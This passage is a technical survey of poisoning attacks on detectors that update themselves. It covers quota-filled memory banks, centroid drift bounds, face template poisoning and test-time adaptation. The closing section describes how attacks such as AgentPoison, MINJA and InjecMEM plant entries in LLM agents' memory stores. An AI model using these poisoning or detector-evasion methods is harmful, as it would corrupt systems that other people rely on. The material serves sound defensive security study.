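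The theorem assumes that the bank grows without limit and that the number of admissions per batch has a maximum. The detector must also fix the number of admissions before each batch arrives, as a quota does. For AdaODD, where the number depends on the inputs, Balachandran shows that the same results hold with a kernel that weights each batch by its admissions. The most demanding assumption is that the expected wrong share depends on the past only through ρ, and changes smoothly enough with it. Two banks with the same ρ are then interchangeable, even if one's errors are scattered and the other's are clustered around a single group of customers. Bursts also break the assumption, since the wrong share depends on whether a burst is under way. Balachandran handles bursts by averaging over the phases of the stream, which describes the long run better than it describes any particular week.

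Balachandran proves that a bank can have two stable equilibria, one low and one high, if its kernel is S-shaped and steep enough in the middle. A small change in the stream could then make the contaminated fraction jump from the low equilibrium to the high one, and undoing the change would not bring it back. The experiments did not look for such jumps.

A limit on the bank's size changes how fast the fraction moves but not where it settles. Suppose a full bank of 1,000 entries admits ten inputs per batch and evicts ten entries at random. On average, the evicted entries are as contaminated as the bank, so eviction alone doesn't change the expected fraction. Balachandran proves that the expected gap to the equilibrium shrinks by the factor 1 − (10/1,000)(1 − b) with each batch. The expected gap halves after about 138 batches with b = 0.5 and about 693 with b = 0.9. The fraction keeps fluctuating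 around the equilibrium, and for b = 0.5 the proved bound on the standard deviation is about ten percentage points.

Many systems evict the oldest entries instead, as Balachandran's implementation did. This adds a delay but does not change the equilibrium, and Balachandran reports no measurable difference between the two methods. *MemStream* (2021), an earlier detector for data streams, combines this eviction rule with a nearest-neighbour score that discounts some neighbours, and presents the combination as a self-correcting defence against memory poisoning. In the urn model, evicting old errors helps only if cleaner entries replace them.

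### The collapse in 96 settings

Balachandran tested the quota rules in 96 settings, each pairing an encoder and its legitimate data with a collection of outliers. The encoders included image classifiers trained on CIFAR, the general-purpose image encoders DINOv2 and CLIP, the text encoder RoBERTa, and LayoutLMv3, which processes scanned documents. In one text setting, for example, film reviews were legitimate and newsgroup posts were outliers. All settings started with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.995, so that updates could raise or lower it. Balachandran ran each setting at contamination rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, in random order and in bursts, with five random seeds.

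The mean AUROC loss of 0.163, relative to the same detector with a frozen bank, and the contaminated fraction above 0.9 both come from bursty streams with rates of up to 10%. (The abstract gives 0.163 as the largest loss, but the results section gives it as the mean.) At a rate of 1%, detection got worse in all 96 settings, by 0.41 in one of them. The detector also raised almost no alarms at its fixed threshold, so an operator who watched only for a surge in false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

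Balachandran then repeated the runs once with five new seeds. The mean loss was 0.114 and the contaminated fraction was 0.93. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of seeds, but the repeat used the same encoders and data collections, so it does not test whether the result holds for others. The fraction was above 0.9 both times although the losses differed by 0.05, which fits Chae and colleagues' finding that the contaminated fraction is a poor guide to accuracy. Balachandran plans to release the code once a journal accepts the paper. Until then, others would have to rebuild the detectors to check the results.

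In a separate test with 12 settings, bursty streams, and rates of 1% and 5%, Balachandran varied the admitted share of each batch and found that a larger share did more damage.

| Admitted share of each batch | Mean AUROC loss, bank of outliers | Runs in which detection got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.082 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.151 | 79% |
| 20% | 0.286 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.307 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.367 | 99% |

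The test shows that the harm does not depend on one badly chosen setting. However, every quota tested was at least as large as the share of outliers in the stream, so the test does not cover quotas small enough for rare outliers to fill.

### Why rare outliers are the worst case

To measure the kernel, Balachandran recorded 4.3 million admissions to banks of outliers and, at each contamination rate, fitted a straight line to the wrong share as a function of ρ. The table gives the intercepts and slopes. The last three columns are calculated from these values and do not appear in the preprint.

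| Contamination rate | Intercept a | Slope b | Equilibrium a/(1 − b) | Fraction after a clean bank has grown tenfold | Share of legitimate inputs in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% | 30% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% | 4% | 50% |

When 1% of the stream is outliers, a bank meant for outliers is 97% legitimate inputs. Picking inputs at random would give 99%, so the detector's scores make the bank barely better than chance. The stream has too few outliers to fill the quota, however well the detector scores them. At 50%, outliers easily fill the quota, and only a fifth of the bank is legitimate inputs. This rule therefore works worst on streams with few outliers, which an operator might expect to be safe.

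The slopes follow the opposite pattern, with feedback strongest at 50%. There it multiplies a clean bank's error rate by ten, but that error rate is only 2%. At 1%, feedback accounts for three percentage points of the equilibrium, and a rule with the same quota but no feedback would still settle at 94%. Balachandran also notes that the intercept drives the collapse at low rates, although feedback is the mechanism in the preprint's main argument.

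The split between intercept and slope at 1% is uncertain, because the intercept describes a clean bank and banks at that rate were rarely close to clean. The quota still supports a high intercept there. With a quota of one tenth and evenly spread outliers, wrong entries would make up 90%, 50%, 0% and 0% of admissions at the four rates even if the ranking were perfect, close to the fitted intercepts of 94%, 51%, 17% and 2%.

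The fifth column shows how quickly a bank that starts clean deteriorates. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, the distance from equilibrium shrinks as a power of the bank's growth. For a straight-line kernel the exponent is 1 − b, so a bank that has grown tenfold keeps 10^−(1−b) of its original distance. It keeps 11% at a contamination rate of 1%, and 79% at a rate of 50%. Strong feedback therefore also makes a bank slow to change, so a trial run that starts with a clean bank can look reassuring for a long time. Recovery is also slow when an operator improves the rule but keeps the contaminated bank.

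An ordinary filter behind the quota helps less than one might expect. Suppose it passes 95% of the outliers and 5% of the legitimate inputs that the quota selects. At a contamination rate of 1%, the equilibrium falls from 97% to 53%, because the quota still selects more than 20 legitimate inputs for every outlier. The 5% is optimistic, since the quota selects the legitimate inputs that look most abnormal. If the quota is a tenth of each batch and the filter uses the same score as the quota, a filter that passes 5% of all legitimate inputs passes about half of the selected ones, and the equilibrium is 94%.

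Balachandran's remedy, the clean-reserve filter, removes the feedback and is also allowed to leave a batch's quota unfilled. By these figures, when outliers are rare, most of the filter's benefit comes from being allowed to admit nothing.

### Does the detector sit on the edge of an epidemic?

The preprint makes stronger claims about the kernel, several of which are inconsistent with its own numbers. The preprint does not include the checks below.

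When Balachandran pools all contamination rates, the fitted slope is between 0.944 and 0.947 in each of the four groups of encoders. The preprint calls these detectors "near-critical by design", because a slope of 1 would mean complete contamination. But a pooled slope near 1 would appear even without feedback, because once a bank's contaminated fraction stops changing, the wrong share of its new admissions equals that fraction. For example, if the wrong share of admissions stays at 97%, 88%, 74% and 20% in four streams without feedback, each bank's contaminated fraction settles at the matching value, and a line through the four points has a slope of exactly 1. Balachandran attributes the pooled slope to the quota rule and not to the encoders, but it still cannot serve as a reproduction number for any single bank.

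Banks of normal examples had a pooled slope of 1.006, which should lead to complete contamination under the theorem's rule for b ≥ 1. But at a contamination rate of 1%, their contaminated fraction stayed close to zero.

The pooled slope also underestimates how fast contamination grows. With b = 0.947, a bank that started clean would have to grow almost 500,000-fold before its contaminated fraction got halfway to equilibrium. Balachandran observed banks of outliers that were at least 90% wrong within a few batches, which the separate fit for a 1% rate easily explains.

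The published coefficients contradict Balachandran's further claim that a is at least 1 − b in every setting, which would make complete contamination the equilibrium every time. The pooled fits for trained image classifiers and for text both have a = 0.045 and b = 0.947, which gives an equilibrium of 0.045/0.053, or about 0.85. Rounding in the coefficients could move this only between 0.83 and 0.87. Among the four groups, only documents, with a = 0.066 and b = 0.944, reach 1, and none of the four separate fits by contamination rate does. The collapse is still real, because a bank that is 85% or 97% wrong is useless as a collection of outliers.

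The straight lines fit well, but not quite as well as reported in the preprint's main text. The main text gives an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of at least 0.996 in all 96 settings, while the appendix gives a median of 0.995 and a minimum of 0.916. Balachandran also fitted the lines to averages over 12 ranges of ρ, which removed most of the scatter.

The claimed success in predicting a critical contamination rate is also weak evidence. Balachandran defines this rate as the lowest one at which the equilibrium is at least one half, puts it at about 1%, and reports that prediction and observation agree to within a factor of about 3.2 in all 96 settings. But 1% was the lowest rate tested, so if the bank is already more than half wrong there, the predicted and observed rates will both be 1%. By this definition the true critical rate is zero, because in a stream without outliers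 everything that enters a bank of outliers is wrong. The informative threshold is the rate at which outliers become common enough for the bank to be mostly right. According to the table of equilibria, it lies somewhere between 10% and 50%, and Balachandran tested no rates in between.

### No attacker, and mostly harmless to banks of normal examples

The collapse can happen without an attacker, since the outliers in these streams were ordinary pictures and texts from other collections. In Balachandran's test with disguised outliers, the contaminated fraction of the quota-filled bank rose only from 0.913 to 0.928, because little of the bank was still clean. An attacker who wants outliers to pass such a detector may not need to poison it, because its losses are greatest in streams where outliers are rare, and they stay rare if the attacker sends few inputs.

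AUROC fell far less for banks of normal examples under the same kind of quota. In bursty streams with contamination rates of up to 10%, the mean loss was 0.026, and 0.028 with the new seeds. The median loss was only 0.002, so a minority of runs caused most of the mean loss. In the test of different quotas, the mean loss never exceeded 0.019. The quota seldom forces errors in this bank when outliers are rare. At a contamination rate of 1%, nearly every batch has enough legitimate inputs to fill the ten places, and a burst of outliers forces errors only while it lasts.

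The risk rises with the contamination rate. Balachandran's fitted slopes for banks of normal examples were 0.04 at a rate of 5%, 0.56 at 10% and 0.96 at 50%. At a slope of 0.96, feedback multiplies a clean bank's error rate by 25, so an error rate of 2% would lead to an equilibrium of 50%. Such a bank may work well for months and then fail during a sustained flood of outliers.

The updates also brought little benefit in these experiments. Adding thousands of correctly identified legitimate inputs to a bank of normal examples changed AUROC by less than 0.005. Balachandran limits this conclusion to embeddings that, like those tested, have been rescaled to vary equally in all directions. Zhang et al. and Yang et al. reported large gains from storing outliers, but mainly in streams where outliers were plentiful. An operator who expects few outliers has little evidence that updates are worth the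 risk.

The small losses for banks of normal examples are weak evidence of security, because the outliers in those runs did not imitate legitimate inputs. Balachandran reports no test of disguised outliers against a quota-filled bank of normal examples. If the attacker changed tactics, the kernel would change too, because the share of admissions that are wrong would then depend on the attacker's choices as well as on ρ.

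## How accepted inputs shift a reference point step by step

An attacker can move a detector's accepted region a long way without sending any input that the filter rejects, because each accepted input shifts the region a little. The urn model can't describe this attack because it counts wrong entries but doesn't include their positions. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how far this attack can move a very simple detector.

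The detector compares each input with a centroid, the average of the inputs it has accepted. It accepts any input within a fixed radius r of the centroid and then recalculates the centroid to include it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular input A that lies outside this radius, such as a request that exploits a bug in a web server. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the centroid, because anyone who can watch the same network traffic can estimate it.

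### The best step lies on the boundary

A new input pulls the centroid towards itself, and more distant inputs pull it further. The attacker therefore chooses the most distant input in A's direction that the detector still accepts. This input lies on the boundary, at distance r from the centroid on the straight line to A. The attacker then repeats the step from the centroid's new position. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, which is the distance the centroid has moved towards A divided by r. If A starts 1.18 radii from the centroid, the detector accepts it once D reaches 0.18.

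When the detector keeps all its data, each new input counts for less than the one before. Starting from n legitimate inputs, the first attack point moves the centroid by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

This is Theorem 3 of the paper, and Nelson and Joseph had published a similar result in 2006. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the displacement.

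A detector with a fixed window computes its centroid from only n inputs at a time. In the simplest version, which Kloft and Laskov call average-out, the detector stores only the centroid and gives each new input a weight of 1/n. Each attack point then moves the centroid by r/n, so after i attack points, D = i/n exactly (Theorem 4).

The table gives the approximate number of attack points needed when n is 1,000 and the attacker sends all the inputs. The first two columns of results follow from the theorems. The last column comes from applying the paper's update rule to a case that the theorems don't cover.

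| Displacement needed | All data kept | Fixed window, average-out | Fixed window, oldest entry evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,090 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

Keeping all data makes a large difference when A is several radii away, but hardly any when it lies just outside the boundary.

### Eviction rules and the price of forgetting

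Evicting a random entry gives the same result as average-out in expectation, because a randomly chosen entry lies, on average, at the centroid.

Evicting the oldest entry helps the attacker more than average-out does. Kloft and Laskov remark only that this rule can be handled similarly, which is true in that the number of points the attack needs is still proportional to the distance. But the original entries leave first, and because they lie behind the moving centroid, removing them pushes it further forward. During the first window, the displacement is about e^(i/n) − 1 if the original entries leave in no particular order. Later, the window contains only attack points, spread along the attacker's path. The newest lies one radius ahead of the centroid and the oldest about one radius behind, so the centroid moves two radii per window, twice as fast as under average-out.

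A detector can also evict the entry nearest to the new one, so that each attack point moves the centroid by only the distance between the two, divided by n. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule in simulations with 100 entries. The attack still progressed at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions it was faster than against average-out, because even the nearest entry is far away. Their 2010 preprint roughly estimates the distance to the nearest entry as n^(−1/d) radii, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 entries, that is 0.1 radii in two dimensions and 0.95 in a hundred. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, although they may vary in far fewer independent directions.

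Keeping all data is the only one of these rules that makes the attack progressively harder, but it also stops the detector from adapting. Suppose the average legitimate input changes after a detector that keeps all data has collected 100,000 entries. After 1,000 new inputs, its centroid has moved 1% of the distance to the new average, while the centroid of an average-out detector with a window of 1,000 has moved 63%. An attacker could use the same number of inputs to move the keep-all centroid by 0.01 radii and the average-out centroid by a full radius. A large window, which Kloft and Laskov suggest as a compromise, slows the attack and legitimate adaptation by the same factor.

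### A ceiling when legitimate inputs keep arriving

So far the attacker has supplied every input. In most systems legitimate inputs arrive as well, and they pull the centroid back. Suppose a share ν of the traffic comes from the attacker. In each step there is a probability ν that an attack point moves the centroid forward by r/n. Otherwise a legitimate input arrives and moves it back by D × r/n on average, because legitimate inputs are still centred on the original position. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement can never exceed

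D = ν/(1 − ν).

Theorem 8 gives the full path for an average-out detector. After i inputs from both sources, the expected displacement is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by at most 0.053 radii on average, one with 20% by 0.25, and one with half of the traffic by a full radius. If A requires a larger displacement than the ceiling, the attack should fail however long it lasts. (The sentence in the journal version that draws this conclusion has the inequality the wrong way round.)

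The size of the window determines how quickly the centroid approaches the ceiling but doesn't change the ceiling. A detector that keeps all its data has the same ceiling, because the same balance of forces applies, but takes much longer to reach it. An operator who wants to keep A out permanently therefore has to limit the attacker's share of the traffic.

The ceiling on the shift depends on the attacker's share of the accepted inputs. Kloft and Laskov's theorem assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate input, which makes this share equal to the attacker's share of the stream. A strict admission filter rejects some legitimate inputs, so the attacker's share of the accepted inputs can be larger. In the earlier example, an attacker who sent 1% of the stream supplied 17% of the new entries, which raises the ceiling from 0.01 to 0.20 radii. A stricter filter has a smaller radius, which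 offsets part of the increase, but the added strictness can still help the attacker.

The theorem also assumes that the average legitimate input stays fixed, but detectors are usually updated because legitimate inputs change. If their average moves 0.1 radii towards A for reasons unrelated to the attack, the ceiling also rises by 0.1 radii.

### Adding a limit on false positives

As the centroid moves towards A, legitimate inputs on the opposite side start to fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centroid back, and the attacker's share of the accepted inputs grows. The attack can then accelerate past the ceiling.

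Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-positive rate. When it exceeds a limit α, the operator discards the current centroid and restores an earlier one that is known to be safe. Theorem 12 shows that the expected displacement then stays below

(ν/(1 − ν) + α)/(1 − α),

in a slightly simplified form. With α = 0 this is the previous ceiling. With α = 0.5% and an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. The proof requires legitimate inputs to be spread symmetrically around the original centroid along the attack direction. Without that condition, the resets themselves could shift the centroid towards A.

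Setting the limit α too low would suspend updates almost permanently, while setting it too high would let an attack through unnoticed. In tests with mixed legitimate and poisoned traffic, Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% to be a workable limit. They also suggest holding back new data (for 24 hours, for example) until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably.

### The web server example

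Kloft and Laskov tested these bounds on web requests they recorded over ten days at a German research institute and on 20 known exploits. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set the radius to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The exploit furthest from the centroid attacked the WebDAV function of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. It required a displacement of 0.179, which the paper rounds to 0.18. Solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for ν gives the critical share:

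ν = D/(1 + D) = 0.179/1.179 = 0.152.

In the simulation, an attacker with 14% of the traffic failed and one with 16% succeeded. The formula limits displacement to 0.163 and 0.190 for these shares, and the attack requires 0.179. If the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Theorem 12 guarantees an expected displacement below 0.179 only up to a share of about 14.8%, slightly less than the published critical value.

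The exploit closest to the centroid required a displacement of only 0.058 and had a critical share of 5.5%. For that exploit, the simulated attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The other 18 exploits had critical shares in between. On a busy website, 5% to 15% of the traffic is hard to generate, but on a quiet one it may be only a few requests an hour.

An attacker whose share of the traffic is just above the critical value makes slow progress. With a 16% share and a window of 1,000, the expected displacement reaches 0.179 after about 3,300 inputs, roughly 530 of them the attacker's. An attacker who supplied all the traffic would need 179 inputs. Keeping all data would have raised that number only to 196, because it barely slows the attacker at the start and all 20 exploits lay close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov also attacked a detector with nearest-entry eviction and a window of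 250, using real byte sequences. The centroid moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, and the attacks succeeded once the number of attack points reached 2% to 35% of the window size.

The ceiling limits the average displacement, but a single run can exceed it by chance. For a share of 14% and a window of 1,000, the paper's variance bound allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.026, which is more than the gap of 0.016 between the ceiling and the displacement needed. The true fluctuations are probably much smaller, because the bound allows legitimate inputs to vary by a full radius along the attack direction. But the attacker needs the centroid to come close enough only once, and can keep trying. An operator should therefore leave a margin below the critical share, particularly with a small window.

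### Why a nearest-neighbour bank has no such ceiling

The ceiling exists because every legitimate input pulls on the same centroid. In a k-nearest-neighbour bank, a legitimate input affects only the region around it, so it doesn't reverse the attacker's changes elsewhere.

With a threshold distance of τ, the attacker can place k points together at the edge of the normal region, then k more a distance τ further out, and so on. Each group makes the next one acceptable. Moving the boundary by 10τ takes about ten groups of k inputs, regardless of the bank's size. If the bank holds n entries and evicts old ones, the attacker only has to keep the latest k points in it, which takes about k/n of the accepted inputs.

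This calculation assumes the attacker can place embeddings freely, but Kloft and Laskov's bounds apply only to detectors that compare inputs with an average, so they give no assurance for a nearest-neighbour bank.

### Poisoning face templates

Face recognition systems that update their stored templates are open to the same attack. In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues gradually poisoned the templates of a simple face verification system based on principal component analysis, an older technique that describes a face as a mixture of standard patterns. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per person and to cases where the attacker knows less about the system.

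Lovisotto and colleagues then attacked modern neural encoders with printed glasses. The first pair makes the attacker's face resemble the owner's closely enough to pass. Later pairs change the face less and less, so the stored samples form a path from the owner's face to the attacker's. To avoid failed attempts, the attacker rehearses on photographs of other people to predict how strong the disguise has to be. These predictions were right at least 79% of the time.

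The researchers simulated 1,000 attacker-victim pairs using a public photograph collection. They added the glasses digitally, so the success rates don't include losses from printing or real cameras. Each victim enrolled ten photographs, and the system kept every sample it later accepted. An attack counted as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The table gives the range of success rates across three encoders when the attacker knew which encoder the system used.

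| How the system compares a face with the template | After 1 injection | After 3 injections | After 10 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centroid, all samples weighted equally | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the centroid, recent samples weighted more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Distance to the nearest sample, all weighted equally | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Distance to the nearest sample, recent weighted more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
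| One-class support vector machine, all weighted equally | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| One-class support vector machine, recent weighted more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

(A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the stored samples.)

Consistent with the geometry, a single poisoned sample is often enough when the system uses only the nearest sample, but rarely when it averages. Giving recent samples more weight is a mild form of forgetting, and with the centroid it made the success rate after three injections roughly four to six times as high. The support vector machine was an exception, because the extra weight made the attack less effective at ten injections.

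Averaging gives little protection to a template built from ten samples, though it does protect a network detector with thousands of inputs. By Kloft and Laskov's logarithmic bound, ten injections can move the centroid of ten enrolled samples by at most 0.69 radii (ln 2). Most attacks on the equally weighted centroid had succeeded within ten injections, so most attackers' faces must have started less than 0.69 radii outside the boundary.

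When the attacker had to craft the glasses on a different encoder, success after ten injections ranged from 5% to 30% and averaged around 15%. For 85% of the pairs, the attacker never produced a sample that the system accepted. Only 2% of the pairs failed because ten accepted samples were too few, so an attacker with a better way of crafting inputs for an unknown encoder could expect results closer to those in the table.

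Monitoring false positives, as Kloft and Laskov propose, would probably have missed the attack. In face recognition, a false positive means the system turns the owner away, and this happened only marginally more often during the poisoning because the owner's samples stayed in the template. A phone also has no separate set of the owner's photographs on which to measure the rate. Discarding old samples speeds up the attack but also makes the damage obvious to the owner. The system in the 2013 experiments did discard them, and according to Lovisotto and colleagues, it rejected the owner more than 40% of the time after five injections and more than 90% after ten.

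### Detecting updates that all point the same way

An earlier defence against template poisoning draws a sphere around the current template and cancels a series of updates that quickly moves the centroid outside it. Lovisotto and colleagues object that legitimate changes can also move the centroid this way. When they plotted one man's photographs, the ones with a moustache formed a separate cluster.

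One proposed defence checks the direction of updates. For each new sample, the system calculates the direction from the template's centroid to the sample and measures its cosine similarity to the previous direction. Poisoned samples all lie towards the attacker's face, so their directions should be similar, whereas most legitimate variation should be more random.

The researchers compared poisoned sequences with 1.1 million legitimate updates, which they grouped to imitate lasting changes in appearance. The table gives equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of poisoned updates the detector misses equals the share of legitimate updates it wrongly flags.

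| Legitimate change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All combined | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses cause the most errors because they shift every embedding in much the same direction, as the attack does. The researchers suspect that the training data included too few people in sunglasses for the encoders to learn to ignore the glasses.

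At this threshold, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures. That is higher than the roughly 92% expected from a detector that misses 7.7% of poisoned updates, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

False alarms harm owners whose appearance really does change. At an error rate of 7.7%, 20 legitimate updates have a 78% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. Each alarm removes legitimate samples, so the template adapts more slowly to the owner's face. For someone who has started wearing sunglasses, the detector would wrongly flag about one update in seven.

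Lovisotto and colleagues tested the detector only on attacks not designed to evade it, and geometry suggests a way around it. An attacker could alternate between samples 45 degrees to the left and right of the direct line. Consecutive steps would then be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0, but each would still make 71% of the progress of a direct step. The attack would need about 41% more injections, provided the attacker can craft samples that precisely.

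The attacker may not need this detour. The poisoned sequences in the test consisted only of the attacker's samples, but a phone's owner would normally unlock it many times between the attacker's visits. If those unlocks also update the template, two poisoned samples will rarely be consecutive. The detector would then have to compare each update with many earlier ones, which would also make it more likely to flag a legitimate change.

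### Template updating in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how easily an attacker can poison the updates of a current biometric system, although such systems still update themselves. Apple's documentation says that Face ID keeps a sample added after a successful match only for a limited number of further matches, whereas accepted samples stayed permanently in the simulation by Lovisotto and colleagues. On a phone that works as Apple describes, a poisoned sample would expire. The attacker could keep access only by returning before the sample expired, and only if a match with a temporary sample can create a new one. According to Apple, Optic ID, the iris recognition on its Vision Pro headset, updates the enrolled template after every successful authentication.

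*Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) describes a system that recognises people by their typing rhythm. The system keeps its main network fixed but updates a small add-on module over several months as the user's habits change. An attacker who influenced these updates would alter part of the model, and that change would be harder to inspect and undo than the addition of a stored sample.

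Other recent work makes it easier to locate the reference point. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered face templates by submitting many artificial templates and observing only whether the system accepted them. The system accepted face images generated from the recovered templates more than 98% of the time. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (October 2026) reported experiments that cut the number of queries needed by over 80%.

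Phones limit the number of attempts and don't let outsiders submit templates directly, so these attacks mainly concern online services that accept templates from outsiders. An attacker could use the reconstructed face to impersonate a user of such a service, and would need poisoning only to gain lasting access with their own undisguised face. The results still support Kloft and Laskov's cautious assumption that the attacker knows the reference point, even when the operator encrypts it.

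## Why checks on single items fail against imitation

Shifting a reference point takes many inputs because the input the attacker wants admitted starts outside the accepted region. Feature-space mimicry doesn't need this preparation because the attacker makes an input whose embedding already lies among accepted ones. A filter that checks one input at a time therefore has no basis for rejecting it.

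### What a distance check measures

Suppose a memory bank of normal examples holds a genuine invoice with the embedding (0.60, 0.80), and the filter admits any input within 0.18 of it. A forged copy with a different bank account number has the embedding (0.64, 0.77). The two embeddings are 0.05 apart, so the filter admits the forgery. It compares only the two numbers in each embedding, and neither depends much on the account number.

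A stricter threshold doesn't help. If the supplier's next genuine invoice has a new layout, its embedding might be (0.52, 0.85), which is 0.09 from the stored one. A threshold of 0.06 would reject this invoice and still admit the forgery.

This insensitivity is partly deliberate, because training teaches the encoder to ignore details that vary among inputs of the same kind, such as account numbers. Any image encoder must also give many different images the same embedding, because there are far more possible images than possible embeddings. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph takes up about 1.2 million bits, while an embedding of 512 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 16,384.

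However, most of those photographs are meaningless noise, so the count doesn't show that any of them has both the content and the embedding an attacker wants. Balachandran's test with disguised outliers doesn't show this either, because it moves embeddings directly and makes no real inputs. Evidence that such inputs exist has to come from real pictures and texts.

### Images

In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture so slightly that people still saw the original object, yet its embedding landed close to that of a chosen picture from another class. When a classifier kept its encoder fixed and retrained only its final layer, one altered picture in the training data could make it misclassify the chosen one. Qian, with lifestyle photographs, and Lovisotto and colleagues, with printed glasses, later used similar geometry against embedding stores that update during use.

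Altered pictures do more or less harm depending on what the attacker knows. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that adjust their weights to the pictures they receive. These classifiers update a model instead of a memory bank, but the attacker similarly sends inputs through the normal channel to change how the system treats other people's inputs.

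Earlier studies had let the attacker read the current weights and other users' pictures, or poison the model before anyone else used it. In Su and colleagues' study, the attacker knows only the initial weights, sees only the answers to their own pictures, and has to poison the model while other users are also sending pictures. To keep up with the changing model, the attacker trains a copy of it on the answers it gives them.

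The table shows the share of other users' pictures that the classifier misclassified on CIFAR10-C, a heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10. All attacks followed the stricter rules, and the poisoned batches were evenly spaced.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Strongest new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 26.6% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
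| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work had suggested. The error of CoTTA and ROID, which both maintain a slowly changing average of the model, rose by less than three percentage points under every attack in this test. Under the new attacks, TENT and RPL, which learn from every picture without filtering, had error rates far above the 43.8% of a classifier that never adapts.

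Su and colleagues devised two new attacks that keep each altered picture's features, as measured in the network's intermediate layers, statistically close to those of the original. For the attack that pushes pictures towards a confident wrong answer, this constraint raised the average error over TENT, EATA and SAR from 20.0% to 42.0%. For the attack that makes the classifier uncertain, it raised the error only from 38.1% to 42.7%. They argue that damage should carry over to other users' pictures if the poisoned pictures have similar features. Imitation can therefore help an attacker, though it isn't always necessary. But the constraint leaves out the final features, which are closer to what a memory bank would store, so the experiment doesn't show that these pictures would pass a distance check.

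Su and colleagues also tested a filter on single inputs, which let the classifier learn only from pictures it classified with high confidence. The filter cut the error from 73.9% to 35.9% against the attack that used uncertain-looking pictures, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% against the attack that used confidently misclassified ones. The latter error fell to 24.0% when the classifier also had to give consistent answers for randomly altered versions of each picture. The attacker tunes the added noise to one picture, so random alterations probably disturb it.

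### Text and scanned documents

Steering a text's embedding precisely is harder than steering an image's, because an attacker has to replace whole words instead of changing pixels slightly. Gowda argues that, for one class of encoders, finding the smallest edit that gives a text the desired similarity is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers little protection, because an attacker does not need the smallest edit.

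In Gowda's tests, AgentPoison's entries had a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to ordinary queries and 0.78 to queries containing its trigger phrase. Two other attacks Gowda tested, MINJA and InjecMEM, need no trigger and enter the memory through conversation. In a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, ten MINJA entries appeared among the top five results for 14% of the targeted queries, and 15 InjecMEM entries did so for 7%. When Gowda replaced part of the store with encyclopedia passages and asked factual questions, the rates were 58% for MINJA and 0% for InjecMEM. To be retrieved, a poisoned entry therefore has to be both on topic and closer to the query than the legitimate entries competing with it.

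Some systems alter the attacker's text before embedding it. Mem0, for example, has a language model rewrite each entry before storing it. In Gowda's test, this cut AgentPoison's retrieval rate from 100% to 0%, presumably because the rewriting didn't preserve the attack's wording. InjecMEM's rate, already low, fell only from 7% to 5%.

Plain false statements can survive this step. In *SMSR*, a June preprint by a single independent researcher, Sharma (2026) had an attacker feed false company policies to an agent in conversation. The agent wrote the memory entries itself, and without a defence it later gave the false answer in 65% of 150 trials. The poisoned entry reached the pool of retrieved candidates every time, but this was an easy test because the store held only 20 legitimate entries and the pool had room for 20. A single poisoned entry would miss the pool only if it was less similar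 to the query than every legitimate entry.

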